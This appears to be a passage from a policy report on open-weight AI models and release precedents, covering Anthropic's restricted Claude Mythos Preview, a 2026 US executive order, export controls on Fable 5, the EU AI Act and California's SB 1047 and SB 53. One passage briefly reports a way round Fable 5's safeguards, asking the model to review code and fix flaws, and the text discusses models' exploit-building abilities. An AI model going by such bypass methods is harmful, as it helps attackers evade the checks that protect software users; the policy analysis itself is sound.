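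Misusing the term "open source" could do harm beyond Llama. If a company gets credit for being open source when it publishes only the weights, it has less reason to publish the training data and code, and researchers may stop asking for them. The growing share of downloads that goes to models without these parts is consistent with this. But a smaller share of downloads doesn't mean that there are fewer fully open models, and many companies that publish only weights might otherwise have published nothing. Nobody has shown that Meta would have released Llama's training data if people had refused to call the model open source, and it probably wouldn't have, because it had copyright lawsuits to worry about.

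People have also become more careful to distinguish open weights from open source. OpenAI described gpt-oss as "open-weight" in its announcement, even though "oss" is the usual abbreviation for open-source software, and Microsoft's industry letter used "open weights" in its title. The clearer term helps researchers understand what a release leaves out, although it doesn't give them any more data.

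A developer can also change its licence from one model to the next. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive standard licence. Two months later it wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, so researchers who had built on the earlier model had to check whether they could do the same with the new one.

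## From company limits on access to government limits

Until 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves whether to release a model. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government had forced two of Anthropic's newer models off the market and was approving OpenAI's customers one by one. If Anthropic's decision led to the government's actions, it would support the precedent argument much more strongly than anything that happened after GPT-2, because competitors can't ignore the Commerce Department as easily as they could ignore OpenAI's example.

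### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. People could use this ability to repair software or to attack it, so Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more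 organisations would join. The announcement followed several weeks of work with existing partners, software maintainers and the US government.

Anthropic has a written policy on when a model is too dangerous to release without extra precautions, but it said in a footnote to the model's system card that this policy had not required the restriction. As with GPT-2, another developer that wanted to follow the company's example therefore had no threshold to test its own model against.

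### Whether the danger justified the limits

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit for it, and Epoch AI assessed the two skills separately.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

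Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the models had looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch is therefore only modest evidence that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview.

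It's less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that people had already checked with several AI tools.

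Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that releasing them widely would probably force people to fix software much faster. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports steady progress on short hacking challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

The result on exploits matters more for the decision to restrict the model. Attackers can't do much with a flaw unless they have an exploit for it. Defenders can use an exploit to check that a flaw is real, but they can often repair the flaw without one. If Mythos Preview had only been good at finding flaws, Anthropic would have had a weaker reason to keep it from the public.

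### The comparison with GPT-2

Critics quickly recognised the pattern of combining safety warnings with restricted access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it "right out of OpenAI's early playbook". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the dangers, gave a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's hacking abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

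The blogger thezvi defended the restriction in *Claude Mythos #3*. He didn't think Mythos Preview was far above the trend given its larger size, but he thought its hacking ability had crossed a threshold that made Project Glasswing necessary.

The comparison with GPT-2 is fair about the publicity and about who chose the partners, but it misses the important difference that software flaws have vendors who can fix them. EFF had objected to OpenAI's talk of responsible disclosure because no vendor could fix fake news, whereas Anthropic gave its model to many of the vendors who could fix the flaws. Government testers and partner companies could also check some of Anthropic's claims, which few outsiders could do with GPT-2 at first.

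Repairing the flaws took longer than finding them. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, reports on its blog that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them by 22 May, or about 6%. It describes this backlog as Anthropic's reason for not releasing the model publicly. The backlog shows that defenders needed time, but also that six weeks of early access had not made most of this software safer. Defenders had less than five months after Anthropic's announcement before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits.

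Some critics also suspected a commercial motive. Techdirt quotes a report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to impose tighter restrictions, which could protect the two companies' lead. A company that already has elaborate safeguards and a policy staff can comply with such rules more easily than a newcomer. However, these fears came from competitors, several of which publish open models or sell the chips to run them, so they had their own interests to protect. If Anthropic did hope for rules that would protect its position, the first serious use of government power that summer went badly for it.

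### An executive order, then a recall

In late May, the White House abruptly postponed signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, after inviting technology executives to watch. Donald Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to these models and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who would get access next.

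PPC Land (2026) and the law firm King & Spalding both describe this as a review of up to 30 days before public release. The order itself places this period before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The government would therefore see a model before selected companies do, and the public might wait well over a month.

The order ruled out using this framework to create mandatory licensing. According to King & Spalding, the White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

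Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after the order. Three days later, on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

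Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details but understood that someone had shown the government a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

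Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same thing without any trick, though it had a strong incentive to play the problem down. If that's true, the method added almost no risk, and the government had an equally good reason to recall GPT-5.5. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Lawyers weren't sure that export controls applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when someone abroad types a prompt and gets an answer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that controls of this kind normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, while this one covered every use by every foreign national.

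Commerce first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required". Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Anthropic chose to keep limiting access to its Mythos models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the next version, Mythos 5.1, as still available only to a small set of vetted organisations.

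### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it launched the model only as a limited preview. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

The Decoder reports that the request came out of talks with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected to need government approval for each customer or to be limited to about 20 partners at first.

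The result went further than the order in some respects.

| Question | The order of 2 June | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | No | OpenAI called it voluntary, but gave up a planned open launch |
| When does the government see the model? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | About a month before the preview |
| Who chooses the partners? | The company and the government together | The government approved each customer |
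| Does the public release need permission? | No | OpenAI launched widely after the administration gave a "green light" on 8 July |

### Why critics call this licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these arrangements a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published its framework. So outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company in the programme could also share its models with foreign governments. The last question was a practical one for Anthropic because the European Commission had announced an agreement on access to Mythos the day before Trump signed the order.

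Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. The other steps depended on the export controls. A company can legally refuse a voluntary request, but after 12 June it had to consider that the government might respond by taking its best product off the market.

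This also helps explain how the administration could have something like licensing without a licensing law. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system by executive order alone, and that courts would quickly have blocked one without a basis in statute. But the Commerce Department already had powers over exports, and using them once may have been enough to produce a similar effect.

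People with different politics agreed with Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argues that the order had always been an involuntary approval system in disguise. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

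The label fits GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for approval before launching. It fits Fable 5 less well. Anthropic worked with the government to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, released the model, and then lost access, which is more like a product recall. Conner's argument also depends on what would happen to a company that refused a request, and OpenAI didn't refuse. A normal licensing system would at least tell companies what they have to do and let them appeal. The Atlantic Council had asked Commerce to publish criteria for restricting a model as part of the new framework, but the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret.

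Conner worries most about the risk of favouritism that secrecy creates. He points out that officials could give one political party's committee early access to a model and refuse the other's without outsiders finding out. There is no evidence that they have done this. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were already criticising the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

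### Did Anthropic's example shape the policy?

The strongest evidence that Anthropic's choice set a precedent is the similarity between Project Glasswing and Trump's order. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave a dangerous model to trusted organisations first so that they could protect important software. Eight weeks later, Trump ordered agencies to design a framework for doing the same. Anthropic had spent part of that time working with the government on expanding Glasswing, so officials knew how it worked.

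Anthropic also argued for government power over releases. Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found too risky. Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. But the essay can't have had much influence on the text of the order, which came out the same month and which the White House had nearly signed in May.

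Other parts of the order have a different origin. PPC Land notes that the review before release closely resembles a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. Officials could have revived that idea without knowing about Glasswing. Models had also been getting better at hacking for some time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) notes that they already had sophisticated abilities in 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a marked improvement in February 2026. With GPT-5.5 also ahead of the trend, the government would probably have faced the same problem within months anyway.

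Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview was dangerous probably affected the timing of the order more than its decision to restrict the model did. Conner says that the model's development triggered the order, which is plausible, but it could have done so whatever Anthropic did with the model. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, officials might have acted sooner and more harshly. The government intervened only three days after Fable 5's public release, even though Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking. If Anthropic had told nobody about Mythos Preview, officials would have had less reason to hurry.

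Anthropic's example did even less to bring about the export controls, because the government was overruling the company's decision to release a model. The government may also have been reacting to more than the model's abilities. The Pentagon had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, and Transformer suspected that officials were using the controls to punish a company they disliked. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on GPT-5.6 to show that Anthropic was not being singled out. Those limits do suggest a wider policy, but the government treated OpenAI more gently, so the dispute may still have affected how harshly it treated Anthropic.

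Altman told staff that the government had asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and said publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Otherwise, the preview looks most like a case of one company following another, and The Information compared it to what Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. Conner thinks OpenAI must also have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a source who spoke to Axios, that OpenAI had been working with the administration since before then. The export controls therefore can't have started those talks, though they may have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse the request.

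On this evidence, the government probably acted because of the growing danger from hacking, and it may have based its approach on Glasswing. This is a weaker kind of precedent than critics of closed release usually have in mind. OpenAI accepted a limit it had not wanted, and dropped it 12 days later when the government allowed it to. It didn't conclude from Anthropic's decision that withholding models was normal.

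### Documents that would settle it

Earlier drafts of the executive order would be the most useful evidence, particularly if they had dates and comments from officials. If a draft from before 7 April already included early access for trusted partners, the idea didn't come from the Glasswing announcement. If that provision appeared only after Anthropic had briefed the White House, it would be much more likely that Anthropic influenced it. Records of those briefings would show whether officials asked about the model's abilities or about how Anthropic chose who could use it.

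The important records on the export controls are the report on Fable 5's safeguards and any tests that Commerce ordered before 12 June. The agencies had until August to develop the classified test, so the government may have acted before it had an agreed way to measure the danger. The files should also show whether anyone compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5. If officials knew that both models could find the same flaws and restricted only Anthropic's, the model's ability to find them couldn't alone explain the decision.

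The two White House offices' messages to OpenAI would show whether the offices cited Glasswing, GPT-5.6's test results, or what had happened to Anthropic. Several senators have asked the administration for information about the framework. Publishing the framework would show companies what the government expects of them, but finding out where those expectations came from would still require the drafts and messages.

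## Precedent arguments in lawmaking on open-weight models

Lawmakers were hearing arguments about precedent long before the US government took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. Developers of open models had been warning since 2023 that a badly written law could end open release, while supporters of regulation hoped that a good law would spread. They relied on precedent in three ways:

- As a slippery slope. A law aimed at a few dangerous models leads to wider restrictions, or frightens developers into withholding models that the law still allows.
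- As an analogy. Open-source software turned out to be useful and fairly safe, so governments should treat open-weight models the same way.
- As a template. Other governments copy the first serious law, including its mistakes.

Each kind of precedent argument needs different evidence. Anyone can check whether a law became a template by comparing it with later laws. An analogy between models and software depends on whether they are alike in the ways that matter. A slippery slope argument is the hardest to check, because if lawmakers drop a law in response to the warning, no one can see what the law would have led to.

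### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted rules for the underlying models too. Its June 2023 draft exempted most open-source AI components but not foundation models, so volunteers who published a language model would have had many of the same duties as Google.

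LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list of images used to train Stable Diffusion, had warned the Parliament in an open letter that April. It argued that making developers monitor or control what others did with their work "could make it impossible to release open-source AI in Europe", and that this would entrench large firms. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future published a longer appeal, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They also thought the Act could set a global precedent.

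Their evidence was that volunteers can't easily pay for outside audits, that people who put code in a public repository often don't know who uses it, and that limits on testing in real conditions would slow research. This describes open projects well, but it doesn't show how many would have stopped.

Negotiators agreed on the final rules of the EU AI Act in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It exempts open models from some duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open licence.

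| Duty | Open model | Closed model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk tests, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers exempted open models from some duties in the EU AI Act but kept the copyright duties, because published weights reveal little about the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The European Commission can also classify models below that limit as having systemic risk.

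The limit doesn't separate more capable models from less capable ones very well. Developers commonly estimate the number of calculations used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses per token and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the limit. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the limit, but R1 was better at reasoning.

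The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrowed the open-source exemption. A model doesn't qualify if its licence depends on how many users a company has, as Llama's does, or if its developer charges for it. PPC Land notes that a model counts as general-purpose under the guidelines from about 10²³ training calculations.

Open release has continued in Europe. The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3 under a standard open-source licence in December 2025, four months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. This is only partial evidence against LAION's prediction, because LAION was criticising an earlier draft of the law, and the final version gave open developers much of what they had asked for.

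Meta's decision to exclude Europeans from some Llama licences is weaker support for the prediction than it appears, because when Meta first announced in July 2024 that it would hold back its multimodal models, it complained mainly about European data-protection law and training on users' data. Mistral is an awkward example for the other side because it lobbied for light rules on foundation models in 2023, then launched its best model as a closed product in February 2024, with Microsoft as a partner and investor. Some members of the Parliament felt that Mistral had used open source to argue for rules that also helped its closed business.

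### The American inquiry of 2024

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* the next day, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain.

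More than 70 people initially signed the statement, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. They accepted that people could misuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. The signatories combined the software analogy with a slippery-slope argument, and cited history in general as evidence without naming a case.

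NTIA received more than 300 comments in early 2024. Supporters of open weights argued that they let universities and small companies take part in AI research, spread control of the market beyond a few developers, and let people use a model without sending their data to its developer. Some warned that if the United States restricted its own open models, the world would use other countries' models.

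OpenAI told NTIA that it had released GPT-2's weights after seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions, but had kept GPT-3 behind an API because GPT-3 was more capable. The company treated GPT-2 as a precedent for gathering evidence before a release. This account fits what happened in 2019 better than the claim that GPT-2 was a precedent for secrecy, but it leaves out the money OpenAI expected to make from GPT-3.

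In a July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The agency thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It judged models by their marginal risk and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the risk became large enough. It also suggested tracking how long open models took to match closed ones, because a new danger in a closed model gives some warning that models anyone can download will soon pose it too.

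Biden's administration followed this approach in January 2025, when it wrote export controls for the weights of the most advanced closed models but not for published weights. Donald Trump's administration cancelled those controls in May. Trump had also revoked Biden's order, but in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 he went further than NTIA and told agencies to encourage open models.

Some commenters predicted that other countries would take the lead in open-weight models if the United States restricted its own. Chinese developers now publish the best ones, even though the United States never imposed such restrictions. American companies gave up the lead mostly through commercial choices, such as Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark.

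NTIA's advice has held up fairly well. As it recommended, government testers monitored open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and their results changed as the models improved. NTIA's plan also included telling developers what level of risk would move the government from monitoring to restriction, but the government hasn't published that threshold.

### What California proposed and what it passed

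In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

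Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the best-known case against the bill in Fortune that August. She predicted that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off, and that academics, who rely on open models, would suffer most. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also objected on behalf of open developers. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared AI to an electric motor, which people can put into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought the law should regulate uses like these rather than the technology itself.

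Wiener and his supporters had answers to many of these objections. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would become responsible for the new version. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, pointed out that the cost threshold exempted almost all academics and start-ups. Wiener also saw the bill as a possible template, as California had passed its own privacy law when Congress did not act.

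The replies didn't resolve the whole problem. A company that published a covered model would still have had to take reasonable care over unmodified copies and versions fine-tuned cheaply, even though it couldn't monitor or withdraw them. This could have deterred companies from releasing the strongest models openly.

But the deterrent would have applied to very few developers at first. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time, was trained with 38% of the computation needed to reach the threshold. Developers could still have published every model that Li's students could download in 2024 on the same terms as before. The objection therefore concerned the next generation of models, and whether the law would deter developers it did not yet cover.

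Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based only on their size and cost, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He did not base the veto on harm to open source. He then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to advise on a better approach.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but dropped the parts open developers had feared most.

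| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Can the law forbid a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Must the developer be able to shut the model down? | Yes, for copies it controls | No |
| Must it hire outside auditors? | Yes | No |
| What must it publish? | A redacted safety plan | A safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million, and a report on each new model |
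| What can the state punish? | Failures of care, with larger penalties after serious harm | Breaches of duties such as publishing and reporting, up to $1 million each |

SB 53 became a template within three months, when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 and described it as building on California's. SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold came from Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the figure for reports to the federal government and is no longer in force.

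SB 1047 never took effect, so it is unknown whether it would have discouraged open development. Meta closed its best model even without it. SB 53 has not visibly discouraged publication. Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company, published Inkling seven months after that law took effect. This is only mild evidence, because the law did not cover Inkling if training the model took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

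The companies' positions on SB 1047 in 2024 also complicate the common claim that closed laboratories want laws against open ones. Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill, but OpenAI, which was not releasing language model weights at the time, opposed it, as did Meta.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

The argument resumed in Washington when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model was nearly as capable as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and that its release triggered a new campaign to defend open weights.

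Officials had considered restrictions before. PPC Land summarises an Axios report of 20 July on four attempts:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories.
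- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that relied on its powers over domestic supply chains.

Officials worried about innovation stopped all four. By July, some of those officials had left, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Kimi K3 had strengthened the case for action. Diplomacy was also a factor. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

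On 24 July, 25 organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter that Microsoft had organised. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. Google and OpenAI had not signed at first but added their names over the first weekend. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X.

The signatories began by comparing open-weight models to open-source software. In the 1980s, open-source developers challenged the belief that software would improve only if companies controlled the code, and their work now supports most of the internet and many military and scientific systems. The signatories predicted that open-weight models would spread AI through the economy in a similar way, and that "premature restrictions" would weaken competition or drive innovation to other countries. Willison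 thought their worry about a ban was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. This is a slippery-slope argument based on a real event, in which a government that had taken a closed model off the market might also act against open ones.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. In his view, banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop the people he was worried about, who were unlikely to be American businesses.

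### Where the letter and the reply disagree

| Issue | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry in models, chips, cloud services and applications | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology |
| Safeguards | More people can find flaws and develop protections | Developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the weights |
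| Testing | Rigorous evaluation, with protections tied to demonstrated harm | Mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Distillation | A normal technique; the law should target only unlawful copying | Supports targeted rules, and wants a crackdown on copying at industrial scale |
| Chips | More computing for American start-ups and researchers | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China |

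Amodei conceded most of what the signatories wanted on competition, and even accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a different benefit of open models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy. A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model gives the company a record that a government can later demand, and may not have a bank card that the company accepts. A local model avoids both problems, though Gladstein admits that the models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. This is one of the clearer cases in which no closed product would meet the need, though neither the letter nor the reply discusses dissidents.

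The facts in dispute over defence will differ from one field to another. In computer security, defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 supports the letter. Three weeks after the letter, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose ability to build exploits supports Amodei's worry. On biology, Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The signatories gave no biological example, so their claim about defence is plausible for software but much weaker as a general rule.

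The software analogy also fails where safeguards matter most. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading open-source code, but nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights, and publishing a corrected model doesn't remove the old copies. Communities also write much of the best open-source software, whereas a single company trains a model like Kimi K3 and usually keeps the training data private. The analogy works better for cost, customer control and research, where most of the benefit comes from being able to copy and modify the software or model.

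Amodei's alternative, testing whether an open model is too risky, also has a gap because he did not specify what result should stop a release. If the tests cover what people can do with a model after removing its safeguards, as they should, a very capable open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passed. A testing law could then stop the most capable open releases without banning open models as a category. That may be the right result for a model that can help someone start a pandemic, but developers of open models have good reason to ask for the threshold in advance.

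He also accepted that testing would work only if it were global and included China. An American law could keep Moonshot's Kimi models off American servers, but it couldn't make the company test a model before publishing it in Beijing.

### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and it has moved to buy Hugging Face. Microsoft rents out computing power. Meta, Mistral, IBM and Reflection publish models, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and customers such as Box and Replit save money when models get cheaper. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but they also publish open ones, and they gave up little by signing.

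Anthropic sells only closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to go public. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources claimed that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban to officials every three to five months. In PPC Land's account, the source did not name the laboratories, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei's denial.

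The measures Amodei supports would help Anthropic. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow the Chinese developers who publish the best open models, and Anthropic already has the staff to handle mandatory tests. He could believe everything he wrote and also benefit from it. The same is true of Huang, whose company would lose sales under the chip controls. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence on defence and safeguards, but in July there was little.

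### What Washington did instead of a ban

By early December 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted in mid-October that the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List over distillation either. It had chosen narrower measures.

The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in July to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems but did not publish the order until October, according to Nagle (2026), *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek, but private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called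 the order discriminatory and objected to recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

In a larger step on 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced American chips remotely. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed this as the end of a loophole that China had used for years. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rules cover servers as well as chips.

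Restricting developers' access to computing abroad could affect open models more than any rule about weights has. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Khawam's legal case for such an approach, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to apply elsewhere.

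The US government ended up closer to Amodei's list than to a ban. It tightened control of chips and put some pressure on distillation, but it has not made safety testing mandatory. Anthropic added its own technical barriers to copying in October. That similarity to Amodei's list is poor evidence that he persuaded anyone. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia and has since returned. Chip controls also had support in both parties long before the letter.

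### China's own policy on open weights

Participants in the American debate assumed that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. This was in doubt in July, when officials in Beijing were discussing limits on foreign access. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the limits could cover even unreleased models. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that some policy analysts thought regulation might soon change.

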